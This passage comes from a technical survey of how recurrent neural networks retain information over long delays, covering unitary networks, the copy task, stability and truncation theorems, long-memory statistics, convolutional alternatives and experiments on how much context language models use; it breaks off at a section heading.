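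Their network had 128 units and about 22,000 weights. At a delay of 1,000 steps, its loss fell to zero after about 2,000 training iterations. At a delay of 2,000 steps, the loss stayed near the memoryless baseline for about 5,000 iterations and then fell to zero. A network with Arjovsky's restricted matrix had 470 units for the same number of weights, and its loss stayed at the baseline at both delays.

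This suggests that long delays require a full unitary matrix, but later work makes that doubtful. Jing, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs*, built the matrix from layers of small rotations, each of which mixes two units:

$$h'_a = e^{i\phi}\,(h_a\cos\theta - h_b\sin\theta), \qquad h'_b = h_a\sin\theta + h_b\cos\theta$$

Training adjusts the angles $\theta$ and $\phi$. The next layer pairs the units differently, so information gradually spreads through the state. With as many layers as units, the product of the layers can be any unitary matrix. The recurrent version, called EURNN, did better than an LSTM at a delay of 1,000 steps with 512 units and only two layers. Those two layers have about 1,000 angles, and one more angle per unit makes about 1,500. An arbitrary 512 × 512 unitary matrix would need 262,144 parameters.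 The method also takes less computation than Wisdom's, which inverts a matrix at each training step. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) uses the same construction as a memory for agents that learn from rewards.

The 2018 comparison of TCNs with recurrent networks included the EURNN in its copy test. The TCN and the EURNN performed about equally well at a delay of 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps and beyond the TCN learned faster and reached a lower loss. Wisdom's network reached zero loss at 2,000 steps, so the EURNN's weaker results probably come from that particular network and its training, not from norm preservation in general.

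### The rotating clock

Henaff and colleagues chose weights by hand to explain how such a network can copy. Their network has a linear state update, $h_t = Ux_t + Vh_{t-1}$. The matrix $V$ consists of $2 \times 2$ blocks, each of which rotates two numbers of the state by a fixed angle at every step. For a string of $S$ symbols and a delay of $T$, every angle is a whole multiple of $360°/(T+S)$. The blocks rotate at different speeds, but after exactly $T+S$ steps, which is how long the network has to carry each symbol, they have all made a whole number of turns and the symbol's contribution to the state is back to its original value.

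A small example has two symbols and a delay of $T = 4$, so each symbol is due six steps after it arrives. The network has six hands, which turn by 60°, 120°, 180°, 240°, 300° and 360° per step. When an A arrives, the network adds an arrow of length 1 pointing to 0° to every hand. For a B it adds an arrow pointing to 180°. The readout takes each hand's component along the 0° direction and averages the six values, so +1 means A, −1 means B and 0 means nothing. The table follows the arrows of a single A:

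| Steps since the A arrived | 60° hand | 120° hand | 180° hand | 240° hand | 300° hand | 360° hand | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° | 0° | 0 |
| 2 | 120° | 240° | 0° | 120° | 240° | 0° | 0 |
| 3 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 0° | 180° | 0° | 0 |
| 4 | 240° | 120° | 0° | 240° | 120° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 300° | 240° | 180° | 120° | 60° | 0° | 0 |
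| 6 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 1 |

Now suppose the string is AB, with A at step 1 and B at step 2. Because the update is linear, the arrows of the two symbols add up. At step 7, A is six steps old and contributes +1, while B is five steps old and contributes 0, so the readout gives A. At step 8, A is seven steps old and contributes 0, while B contributes −1, so the readout gives B. One more number in the state acts as a switch. It falls a little with each blank and jumps above zero when the delimiter arrives, and the network outputs blanks while it is negative.

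In the example, the hands hide a symbol perfectly because there is one hand for each possible speed. Henaff's team used random speeds and a random starting direction for each symbol, so the symbols not yet due interfere slightly with the one that is. With $S$ symbols and $d$ hands, the interference is typically around $\sqrt{(S-1)/d}$. For ten symbols and 128 hands this is about 0.27, against a signal of 1. In simulations with 128 hands, success depended on the length of the string and the size of the alphabet but not much on the delay, so the state does not have to grow as the delay gets longer.

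The construction also explains why norm-preserving networks learn the copy task so quickly. In suitable coordinates, any orthogonal matrix amounts to a set of such rotations, so a random one already contains rotations at a range of speeds. Training only has to adjust these speeds until the rotations all return to their starting positions at the right time. For ten symbols and a delay of 500, the allowed angles per step are 0.7° apart, so every rotation starts within about 0.35° of one. Training still has to correct this small error, because it can add up to half a turn over 510 steps.

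The team tested this with networks that had a linear update and a matrix that training could change freely. Networks with 80 units that started from a random orthogonal matrix solved the copy task almost immediately, but those that started from the identity matrix never solved it. The identity matrix leaves the state unchanged at each step, so the state is just the sum of the symbols' vectors, and the strings AB and BA produce the same sum.

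On the adding problem, the results were reversed. The identity start worked well, and the random orthogonal start worked only after very long training or not at all. The running total has to stay readable at all times, but rotating the hidden state keeps moving it. One network could handle both tasks when its readout also received the length of each rotating part of the hidden state, which rotation does not change. This network copied easily and learned to add approximately, though more slowly than the network with the identity start.

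### What the clock does not store

In the rotating clock, the state contains every symbol throughout the delay, since a rotation loses no information. But the readout can recognise a symbol only when the hands realign. If the delimiter came ten steps early, all 30 bits would still be in the state, but interference would prevent the same readout from recovering them. So a network can pass the standard test by timing one fixed delay, without being able to hold the symbols until the delimiter arrives at an arbitrary time.

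In *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, Lee (2026) measured this difference between keeping information and being able to read it. Lee studied noisy linear memories that take in one binary value over 24 steps and then hold it while a known, reversible update changes the state at each step. A readout trained to recover the value after 128 steps was right 77% of the time, but the same readout was at chance (50%) after 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 steps. Readouts fitted separately at those times were again right 77% of the time, so the memory had lost none of the information. Correcting a readout for the known update also restored its decisions.

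### When the delay varies

Henaff's team also tested a version in which the delimiter arrives at a random time. Networks with a linear update and a linear readout cannot solve this version, however many units they have. To see why, suppose the string is either AB or BA, and compare two situations in which it arrived equally long ago. In the first, the delimiter has just passed and the first symbol is due. In the second, the delimiter came one step earlier and the second symbol is due. The network outputs A when the score for A exceeds the score for B. Because everything is linear, A's score minus B's is the sum of one part that depends on the string and another that depends on when the delimiter came. The string part is the same in both situations. For AB, the network must output A in the first situation and B in the second, so the timing part must be larger in the first. For BA, it must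 be smaller in the first. The timing part doesn't depend on the string, so it cannot meet both requirements.

The experimental results were consistent with this argument. None of the networks with a linear update beat chance at delays of up to 100 steps. This included the network whose readout also received the lengths of the hands, which the argument does not cover. An 80-unit LSTM solved the task, although slowly. Henaff and colleagues regarded this as a classic example of how a detail of an artificial test can favour one kind of network.

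The delay need not be fixed if the input determines how the state changes. A gated network can keep its state unchanged while blanks arrive, then start moving through the stored symbols when the delimiter appears. Henaff's team noted that their clock would also work if the input could select the update matrix, provided the network stored $d^2$ extra numbers to track how far the clock had rotated.

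Chandar, Sankar and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies*, compared ten recurrent networks, each with about 23,500 weights, on copy tasks with fixed and variable delays of 100 and 200 steps. The EURNN solved the fixed-delay task within a few hundred updates but performed poorly when the delay varied. The fastest learner on the variable-delay task was their own design, the non-saturating recurrent unit (NRU), followed most closely by the forget-gate-only LSTM and the chrono-initialised LSTM.

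The NRU has a separate memory vector $m_t$, which the network changes only by adding and subtracting:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i^{w} - \sum_i \beta_i v_i^{e}$$

The network uses its input and state to compute the directions $v_i^w$ and $v_i^e$ in which it writes and erases, and the amounts $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. No logistic gate multiplies the old memory, so its contents do not fade on their own. Chandar and colleagues examined the memory of a network trained at a delay of 100 steps. It changed while the ten symbols arrived, stayed the same during the wait and changed again once the marker appeared. This method works at any delay. They compare the EURNN, by contrast, to a fixed clock.

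### The difficulty of forgetting

A network that preserves all information cannot discard what it no longer needs. Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units*, explain this with rotations. If each input turns the state by some angle, the angles add up. The final angle then depends equally on every input, which is why the gradient does not vanish. To erase the effect of an early input, a later rotation would have to undo exactly that angle, but the rotation at each step does not depend on the current state. Useless information therefore accumulates in a state with a limited number of dimensions.

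They tested this with a denoising task. Ten symbols appear at random positions in a sequence of 200 steps, a noise character fills the rest, and the network must output the ten symbols in order at the end. The GRU solved the task, but the EURNN stayed at the baseline. Chandar's team ran the task at 100 steps, and every network except the EURNN learned to denoise.

Forgetting is probably not the main cause of this failure. The noise is always the same character, so a network can ignore it by giving it an input vector of zero. But the symbols appear at random positions, so the time between a symbol's arrival and its place in the answer varies from one sequence to the next. This is the variable-delay problem again, and a clock would fail on it even without any forgetting.

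Jing and Gulcehre's team put an orthogonal matrix inside a GRU and kept the gates. This network, the GORU, solved both the denoising task and the copy task at a fixed delay of 200 steps, while their GRU and LSTM stayed at the baseline. In Chandar's comparison of ten networks on seven tasks, the GORU ranked in the top two on only one task, while the NRU did so on all seven.

The inability to discard information matters more on some data than on others. On the scrambled digit images, Chandar's EURNN reached 94.5%, ahead of the GRU's 92.4% and the LSTM's 89.9%. It had 1,024 units for 784 pixels, so it could store every pixel and didn't have to discard any. When the networks predicted the next character of newspaper text, the EURNN did worse than the GRU, at 1.77 bits per character against 1.45.

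Noise also limits how well a recurrent network retains information, an effect the copy task does not measure. Lee analyzes recurrent systems that are power-bounded in both directions, meaning that applying the update or its inverse any number of times never enlarges a vector beyond a fixed factor. Every orthogonal matrix has this property. Lee assumes that fresh random noise enters the state at every step and asks how precisely an ideal observer could recover a past input. With an orthogonal matrix, the information about each of the last $n$ inputs is exactly $1/n$ of what is available about an input that has just arrived in an empty memory. For other matrices of this type, this information also falls in proportion to $1/n$.

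After 1,000 steps, the newest and oldest inputs in an orthogonal network are therefore equally blurred, at 0.1% each. For a network that keeps 99% of its state per step, Lee's formula gives about 2% for the newest input and about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ for the oldest. Forgetting therefore keeps recent inputs clear, because it removes old noise along with old content.

A gate can avoid this trade-off by closing the memory to new input once the needed information is stored. In Lee's experiments, closing the connection into the memory after writing kept the information constant between 64 and 4,096 steps. When the connection stayed open, noise kept entering and the information fell by a factor of nearly 120 over the same range. These were small linear systems with fixed recurrent weights, so the figures illustrate the principle but don't describe trained networks. The copy task has no noise and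 its blanks are always the same, so a network can do well on it without this protection.

### A memory with decaying and non-decaying parts

Recent work tries to combine lasting memory with controlled forgetting. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* starts from a weakness of norm-preserving networks that the gradient bound already shows. An orthogonal matrix $W$ preserves length, but the gradient passes through $DW$, and the slopes in $D$ change with the input. The paper proves that if these slopes can come arbitrarily close to zero, as they can for tanh, then for any choice of weights, some values of $D$ make the gradient fade or grow. This also holds for networks whose state depends directly on any finite number of earlier states.

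The proposed alternative, SpatialRNN, moves the memory out of the units and into a second vector $\psi_t$, called the medium, which behaves like a surface carrying waves. The units write to the medium and read from it. In its simplest form,

$$\psi_t = A\,\psi_{t-1} - \alpha\,\psi_{t-2} + B h_{t-1}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices and $\alpha$ is a single number. The slopes in $D$ now enter through an added term and no longer multiply the whole update. If $A$ is symmetric and the feedback from the units is weak enough, each component of the gradient changes from step to step by a factor $z$ that satisfies

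$$z^2 - \mu z + \alpha = 0$$

The input can affect only $\mu$. As long as $|\mu| < 2\sqrt{\alpha}$, the two solutions are a pair of complex numbers with absolute value $\sqrt{\alpha}$. On the clock, the input can change how fast a hand turns but not its length. A block of the medium with $\alpha = 1$ does not fade, and a block with a smaller $\alpha$ fades at a known rate. The network has several blocks, so it can include both kinds.

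On a copy task with five symbols, a SpatialRNN with 56 units and 6,800 weights reached about 99% accuracy at every length tested, up to 1,024 steps. One of its four blocks had $\alpha$ fixed at 1. Recurrent networks with direct connections to as many as 15 earlier states, and up to 17,700 weights, lost accuracy as the sequences grew. In another run, at 128 steps, the network learned $\alpha$ for every block. Accuracy stayed at chance until one $\alpha$ came close to 1, then rose quickly, while other blocks kept smaller values. The LSTM has a similar problem with its forget gate. Because learning $\alpha$ from a random start can be slow, the researchers fixed one $\alpha$ at 1 in their main experiments.

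A test with noise after the relevant input shows the benefit of having both kinds of block. The network read a small colour image row by row in 32 steps, then random noise up to a total of 1,000 steps, and then had to classify the image. Its accuracy did not depend on the amount of noise, but at 57.8% it was below the 60.5% of the best recurrent network in the comparison.

The guarantee assumes that $D$ stays the same from step to step, but a product of different matrices can grow or shrink even when each one alone would do neither. This seems to matter little in a network trained on scrambled digits, where the measured gradient changed by only about 6% over 783 steps. The copy experiment also used a fixed delay at each length, so it doesn't show whether SpatialRNN can copy when the delay is unpredictable.

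## Why stable recurrent networks behave like finite windows

Norm-preserving networks keep everything they read, but most recurrent networks lose part of their state at every step. Miller and Hardt proved that if a network forgets at a guaranteed rate, its outputs are almost the same as those of a network that sees only a fixed number of recent inputs. Their proof gives a formula for that number. If forgetting is slow enough, the number can exceed every delay in the copy experiments.

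### The contraction condition

A recurrent network with update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ is stable if there is a number $\lambda < 1$ such that, for any two states $h$ and $h'$ and any input $x$,

$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x)\| \le \lambda\,\|h - h'\|$$

Every update therefore brings any two states closer together. If two sequences differ only in an early symbol, the effect of that symbol on the state shrinks a little with each later step.

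A plain tanh network is stable if its state-to-state matrix $U$ shortens every vector, because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. Bengio's single neuron, with its self-connection of 1.25, is not stable because states that start at its two resting values never converge, which lets it store a bit.

The conditions for an LSTM are much stricter. Suppose no forget gate exceeds 0.9. The absolute values of the weights in each row of $U_f$, the forget gate's recurrent matrix, must then add up to less than 0.01. The limit is 0.1 for the input and output gates and 0.025 for the candidate content. Even then, Miller and Hardt prove only that several updates together contract, and they leave open whether a single update does.

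### From contraction to a window

Let two copies of a stable network read the same inputs from different starting states. After one step, the distance between their states is at most $\lambda$ times what it was. Applying this $k$ times gives

$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le \lambda^k\,\|h_{t-k} - h'_{t-k}\|$$

Now let the second copy be a truncated network, which starts from a zero state $k$ steps ago and so reads only the last $k$ inputs. Its state differs from the full network's by at most $\lambda^k \|h_{t-k}\|$, and it remains to show that $h_{t-k}$ cannot be very large. Suppose that no input is longer than $B$, that a change in the input changes the new state by at most $L$ times as much, and that a zero state stays at zero when the input is zero. Then $\|h_t\| \le \lambda \|h_{t-1}\| + LB$. Repeating this inequality gives a geometric series, so the state is never longer than $LB/(1-\lambda)$.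 Truncation therefore changes the state by at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{LB}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}\right)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

With $L = B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives these windows:

| Contraction factor $\lambda$ | Window that suffices |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 steps |
| 0.9 | 66 steps |
| 0.99 | 917 steps |
| 0.999 | 11,508 steps |

Each time $\lambda$ gets ten times closer to 1, the window grows slightly more than tenfold. Part of the growth comes from the strict error limit, since the state can have a length of up to 100 at $\lambda = 0.99$. With an allowed error of 1% of that maximum, 459 steps would be enough.

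A network with a window of 917 steps can still retain traces of older inputs. At $\lambda = 0.99$, two strings processed 1,010 steps ago can leave states that differ by up to about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ of the original difference, and a very sensitive readout could distinguish them. Miller and Hardt account for this by multiplying $LB$ in the formula by the readout's sensitivity. A readout that magnifies differences 10,000 times doubles the window at $\lambda = 0.99$.

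At $\lambda = 0.999$, the theorem permits a state that can retain information over every copy delay up to 2,000 steps. *Naju* (2026), which describes a state-space model with separate controls for keeping and writing information, reports that a value multiplied by 0.999 at every step still has 13.5% of its original size after 2,000 steps. Stability alone therefore cannot explain why LSTMs fail at a delay of 500 steps, which depends on how close to 1 training brings the forgetting factor.

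Miller and Hardt add that a recurrent network that no feed-forward network can approximate must be unstable, and that its gradients must therefore explode. The instability follows from the theorem, but the claim about gradients is too strong. Norm-preserving networks have $\lambda = 1$, where the theorem does not apply and the gradient bound of Arjovsky and colleagues still prevents explosion.

### Training the truncated network

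The window formula compares two networks with the same weights. Miller and Hardt showed that, under certain conditions, the weights also stay close during training, because small differences in the gradient do not accumulate over many updates.

They start the full and the truncated network from the same weights. The two gradients differ by at most $\gamma k \lambda^k$, because contributions from more than $k$ steps back are tiny and the more recent ones are nearly the same in both networks. The gradient also changes smoothly with the weights, at a rate of at most $\beta$, which limits how much one update can magnify an existing difference. If the step size at update $t$ is $\alpha/t$, then after $N$ updates

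$$\|w_{\text{full}} - w_{\text{trunc}}\| \le \alpha\,\gamma\,k\,\lambda^k\,N^{\alpha\beta + 1}$$

If $k$ is large enough, the decay of $\lambda^k$ outweighs the other factors, so gradient descent gives both networks nearly the same weights, and they make nearly the same predictions.

The required window length $k$ depends heavily on the step size. The constant $\gamma$ grows as $(1-\lambda)^{-2}$ and $\beta$ as $(1-\lambda)^{-3}$. With all other constants set to 1, $\lambda = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 updates, the bound guarantees a weight difference of at most 0.01 only when the window is at least about 66,000 steps long, a thousand times longer than the window for fixed weights. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a window of about 830 steps is enough. These are worst-case figures, and the actual difference could be far smaller.

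The shrinking step size is unusual in practice. Over 1,000 updates, steps of $\alpha/t$ add up to only about $7.5\alpha$, compared with $1{,}000\alpha$ for constant steps. Miller and Hardt tested whether the theorem needs this schedule by training small random networks with $\lambda = 0.75$ and a window of 35 steps for 200 updates. The difference in weights followed the bound with steps of $\alpha/t$ but not with constant steps or steps of $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent, not adaptive methods such as Adam. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what stable networks can learn than about any particular training run. However, Miller and Hardt also found that networks trained on text and music without a stability constraint lose little performance when truncated.

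### Long memory as a statistician defines it

Statisticians define long memory by how quickly the correlations within a series fade. Let $\gamma(k)$ be the covariance between two values of a series that are $k$ steps apart. The series has long memory if the sum of $\gamma(k)$ over all $k$ is infinite, and short memory if the sum is finite.

Correlations that shrink by a constant factor per step have a finite sum, but those that fall as a power of the lag $k$ may not. The standard example of an infinite sum is the fractionally integrated process, in which each value depends on all earlier ones with weights that fall as $k^{-1-d}$. For $d$ between 0 and 0.5, its covariances fall as $k^{2d-1}$, too slowly for their sum to be finite.

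Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, asked whether recurrent networks can generate such a series. In their setup, the network produces an output, random noise is added to it, and the network reads the noisy result as its next input. Nothing else enters from outside. Let $M$ be the combined update of output and state. They prove that the series has short memory if there are numbers $a < 1$ and $b$ such that, for every combined vector $v$ of output and state,

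$$\|M(v)\| \le a\,\|v\| + b$$

Under this condition the process cannot drift to infinity, and the noise keeps mixing it. The effect of any past value on the distribution of later values therefore fades exponentially, and so do the correlations between them.

A tanh network with a bounded output function meets the condition whatever its weights, because its outputs and states stay within a fixed range. An LSTM meets it if its forget gates stay below some $a < 1$. Its new cell value is then at most $a$ times the old one plus 1, since the input gate and the candidate content never exceed 1 in size. This bound on the gates is a mild assumption, because Zhao and colleagues scale the inputs to between −1 and 1, and with finite weights the logistic function then stays below some number less than 1. They find that a linear network has short memory exactly when all the eigenvalues of its update matrix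 are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

### What the short-memory proof leaves open

The condition of Zhao and colleagues is much weaker than contraction. Bengio's neuron satisfies it, although without noise the neuron can hold a bit forever. The proof relies on noise, which eventually pushes the neuron from one resting value to the other.

The proof has a gap because it treats the noise as affecting every part of the output and state, whereas in the model the noise enters only through the output that the network reads back. A tanh unit with a self-connection of 2 and no connection from the output never receives noise, so it keeps its sign forever, which contradicts the result as stated. The theorem holds for networks in which noise reaches every unit that stores information. An LSTM that shuts its input gate almost completely can come close to behaving like the tanh unit.

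The theorem also leaves out external input. Zhao and colleagues point out that long-range dependence in such input would carry over to the output, whatever the network's own memory. Their proof therefore covers the series a network can generate by itself, but not its ability to recall symbols it is given, as the copy task requires.

The definition depends only on behavior as $k$ goes to infinity. The next table compares two series whose correlations shrink by a constant factor at each step with two fractionally integrated series.

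| Steps apart | Factor 0.9 per step | Factor 0.999 per step | Power law, $d = 0.1$ | Power law, $d = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-46}$ | 0.37 | 0.0004 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0 to 400 decimal places | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.11 |
| Sum over all distances | finite | finite | infinite | infinite |

The series with a factor of 0.999 has short memory by definition, yet its correlation at 1,000 steps is more than 800 times that of the long-memory series with $d = 0.1$. The long-memory series has the higher correlation only after about 9,500 steps. For any particular copy delay, a forgetting factor close enough to 1 preserves as much of the signal as desired, so we cannot predict failure at that delay from a proof of short memory in this sense.

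### Polynomial decay in a network

Zhao's team needed a different definition of long memory for networks that read outside inputs. They write the output as a weighted sum of all past inputs plus noise, and count the network as having long memory if some of the weights fall as $k^{-1-d}$, where $k$ is the number of steps since the input. In a linear recurrent network, the weight on the input from $k$ steps ago is a product containing $U^k$, so it fades exponentially if the network is stable.

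To get slower decay, they added a filter that feeds a weighted sum of past inputs into a plain recurrent network. The weights follow the power law, with a learned $d$. They tested the filtered network on a synthetic long-memory series and on records of stock-market volatility, road traffic and tree rings, training each network from 100 starting points. On the synthetic series, the average error was 1.088 with the filter, 1.162 for the plain network and 1.134 for the LSTM. The filtered network was significantly better than the plain network on all four datasets and better than the LSTM on all but the stock-market data.

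If each network is judged by its best run instead, the advantage on the synthetic series nearly disappears, at 1.021 against 1.027 for the LSTM. The filter seems to have helped more by making a good solution easier to find than by making a better one possible. A similar filter inside the LSTM's cell did not help when it reached back 100 steps, but when it reached back only 25, it could outperform the ordinary LSTM on the synthetic and traffic series. The filter in the plain network is cut off after 100 steps, so the part added to represent long memory is a finite window.

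A fairly short window can predict a long-memory series well. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, calculated how much accuracy a forecaster loses by seeing only the last $L$ values of a fractionally integrated series of order $d$. For large $L$, the variance of the error in predicting the next value rises by a fraction of about $d^2/L$. With $d = 0.4$ and $L = 100$, that is 0.16%. Correlations can therefore persist for thousands of steps even though the old values add almost nothing to a forecast based on the recent ones.

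A recurrent network can also imitate polynomial decay by combining many exponentials, as an LSTM does when its cells forget at different speeds. Under an earlier theory called the "curse of memory", the number of parameters might have to grow exponentially for targets that decay this slowly. Song found that linear recurrent networks can be much smaller than this when the weights fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 1$. The best forecast error with $r$ state values shrinks roughly as $e^{-c\sqrt{r}}$ for some constant $c$, and Song proved that networks can achieve this rate and that none can beat it. Reducing the error from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ therefore takes about four times as many state values.

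The cheap solution needs some exponentials that fade very slowly. Song also proved that if every update contracts by a factor of at most $\rho$, an error of $\tau$ requires

$$-\ln \rho \;\lesssim\; \tau^{1/(2\alpha - 1)}\,\ln(e/\tau)$$

where the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. With that constant set to 1 and $\alpha = 1.5$, an error of $10^{-4}$ requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.90, and an error of $10^{-6}$ requires at least 0.985. This is a necessary condition, and a network that meets it may still forecast badly.

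### Replacing a recurrent network with a convolutional one

Miller and Hardt's truncated network still uses a recurrent update inside its window. Unrolled into a feed-forward network, it has one layer per step and up to $k$ times as many weights. They conceded that recurrent networks would be unnecessary only if ordinary feed-forward networks, such as convolutional ones, could do the same job more efficiently.

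A rule that turns an input sequence into an output sequence has approximately finite memory if, for every error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a window such that erasing all inputs before it changes no output by more than $\varepsilon$. Hanson and Raginsky (2019), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps by Temporal Convolutional Nets*, proved that if such a rule is also continuous and works the same way at every time step, a convolutional network with a long enough window can approximate it as closely as one likes.

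Hanson and Raginsky's result covers more recurrent networks than contraction does. For example, take a linear network where $U$ has the rows $(0.5,\ 2)$ and $(0,\ 0.5)$. $U$ turns the vector $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 0.5)$, which is about twice as long, so the network is not stable in Miller and Hardt's sense. After ten steps, however, the vector's length has shrunk to about 0.04. Hanson and Raginsky handle such networks by measuring distance differently, so that every step contracts.

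They also allow slower than exponential forgetting, as long as the remaining influence of old states has a finite sum. The guaranteed window can then be too long to be useful. If the influence of a state $k$ steps back falls as $1/k^2$, a window of about 100 steps brings the sum of the neglected part below 0.01. If it falls as $1/k^{1.1}$, the window has to be about $10^{30}$ steps long.

The guarantee on size is weak too. For a window of $m+1$ inputs, the bound on the network's depth is a number raised to the power $m+2$. With $m = 66$ and a base of only 2, the bound would be about $3 \times 10^{20}$ layers. It is this large because it covers every continuous rule, and simple rules need far fewer layers.

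Conversely, a recurrent network can imitate any finite window by storing the last $m$ inputs in its state and shifting them by one place at each step. In principle, then, the two kinds of network can approximate the same rules with finite or nearly finite memory. In practice, the question is how many resources each kind needs to implement a given rule.

### What is cheap for each network

The cost is easiest to compare when the output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

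$$y_t = \sum_{s \ge 0} \rho(s)\, x_{t-s}$$

The memory function $\rho(s)$ gives the influence of an input $s$ steps later. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023) explains that $\rho$ is a sum of exponentials with no cutoff in a linear recurrent network, but is exactly zero outside the window in a linear convolutional network.

*Approximation Theory of Convolutional Architectures for Time Series Modelling* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2021) gives one example that favours each side. A single recurrent unit reproduces $\rho(s) = \gamma^s$ exactly, for any $\gamma$ below 1. A convolutional network with filters of size 2 and doubling dilations needs 9 layers before the first weight outside its window falls below 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and 13 layers at $\gamma = 0.999$. The number of layers needed grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but very slowly. Each layer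 needs only one channel, because a filter with the weights 1 and $\gamma^d$ at dilation $d$ multiplies the signal by $\gamma^d$ whenever it delays the signal by $d$ steps.

The second example is an impulse, where $\rho$ is 1 at a distance of $2^K$ steps and 0 everywhere else, so the output repeats the input after a fixed delay. About $K$ convolutional layers with one channel each are enough. A linear recurrent network whose components fade without rotating needs more than roughly $2^{(K-1)/2}$ units, because a sum of a few fading exponentials cannot change abruptly far from its start. An error of 0.01 requires at least 23 units at a delay of 1,024 steps and 714 at a delay of about a million.

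Jiang, Li and Li identify this impulse with the copy task, but it requires more memory. The input can be a new number at every step, so a recurrent network that reproduces it exactly must store as many numbers as there are steps in the delay. In the standard copy task, the network has to store only ten symbols, however long the delay. The rotating clock of Henaff and colleagues takes advantage of this smaller memory requirement. The bound does not apply to the clock either, because its components rotate.

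For a convolutional network, the pattern of the important distances also matters. Jiang, Li and Li compare a target that adds the inputs from 17, 18, 25 and 26 steps ago with one that adds those from 9, 15, 19 and 26 steps ago. The first is easier to approximate because 25 and 26 are each eight steps further back than 17 and 18, so one layer with a dilation of 8 can reuse the same result. The second lacks this regularity and needs more channels. By their bound, the second target is also harder to approximate than $\rho(s) = 1/s$, which never reaches zero but is very regular.

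### Testing networks on a chosen memory function

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested these theoretical comparisons experimentally in *Numerical Investigation of Sequence Modeling Theory using Controllable Memory Functions*. They generated random inputs and computed each target as a sum of inputs weighted by a chosen memory function, with a tanh applied before and after the sum. One setting controls how slowly the function decays or how far back it reaches. The memory functions were exponential decay, power-law decay, impulses and a shifted Airy function, which oscillates. They trained an LSTM, a TCN, a Transformer and the state-space model S4D. The sequences for the LSTM, the TCN and S4D were 1,024 steps long, and the TCN's ten layers covered all 1,024 steps.

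The recurrent networks were sensitive to the rate of decay, as the theory predicts. The TCN's error also rose as exponential and power-law decay became slower, but it stayed nearly constant for the impulse, however far back it lay. The proposed explanation is that the TCN's error depends on how much of the memory function remains after removing its largest values, which a TCN can cover with its filters. An impulse has only one nonzero value, so nothing remains.

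The experiments also measured how quickly a network learns, separately from what it can represent. An LSTM reached a given error in about the same number of training steps however slowly the exponential or power law decayed. For the impulse, the number of steps rose steeply with distance, consistent with earlier theory that the training time of linear recurrent networks grows exponentially with distance. The TCN learned impulses less reliably than smooth functions, and some starting points led to much lower errors than others. Adding layers to the recurrent and state-space models helped with impulses but made smoothly decaying targets harder.

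The power-law tests cover only fairly quick decay. With the listed settings, the slowest function falls roughly as $s^{-3.3}$, so almost none of it lies beyond the end of the sequence. Long memory in Zhao's sense requires an exponent between 1 and 1.5. The impulse test has the same complication as the theoretical example, since a new random number arrives at every step. An LSTM repeating inputs from 500 steps ago must keep 500 numbers at once, so its slow progress reflects the capacity of its state as well as the length of the delay.

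## How much history networks use on text and music

The copy task requires a network to retain distant inputs, but in text and music the last few words or notes often predict the next one fairly well. How long a network can copy therefore doesn't show how much history it uses on real data. An LSTM language model from 2018 used about 200 words of context and ignored the order of all but the last 50. Newer recurrent language models use considerably more, though more distant words still affect their predictions less.

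Researchers usually score language models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per word. A perplexity of 60 means the network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words, so lower is better.

### Removing and shuffling an LSTM's context

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained a three-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank (0.9 million training words of newspaper articles) and on WikiText-2 (2.1 million training words of Wikipedia). They then altered the context at test time without retraining the network. In the simplest experiment, the network received only the last $n$ words before each word it had to predict. As $n$ rose from 5 to 1,000, the loss gradually approached its value with the full context. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value at about 150 words on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2.

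Changing the size of the network, the dropout or the length of backpropagation through time changed the perplexity but not this pattern. The result for backpropagation length is a little surprising, because the standard setting carried the error back only about 70 words, and the network used two to three times that much history. Language-model training usually passes the state from one stretch of text to the next even though the gradient stops between them, and an LSTM that has learned to hold a topic for 70 words can go on holding it. Truncated training therefore limits which dependencies the network can learn directly from the gradient, but does not strictly limit how much history it uses once trained.

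The network used 200 words of context on average, but the amount varied widely between words. It needed no more than the last 50 words to predict words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text, and more than 200 to predict rarer words. It relied on the last ten words to predict determiners such as "the".

Khandelwal's team next gave the network 300 words of context and scrambled parts of it. Shuffling a span of 20 words raised the loss a lot when the span came right before the target word, but hardly at all when it lay more than 20 words back. Shuffling or reversing everything beyond the last 50 words had no effect. Replacing those distant words with unrelated text raised the loss, so the network was using the words but not their order.

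On the Penn Treebank, deleting every noun, verb, adjective and adverb more than five words back in the context raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for deleting the same number of words at random. Deleting the other words, such as prepositions and determiners, raised it about as much as random deletion did.

### Copying words in real text

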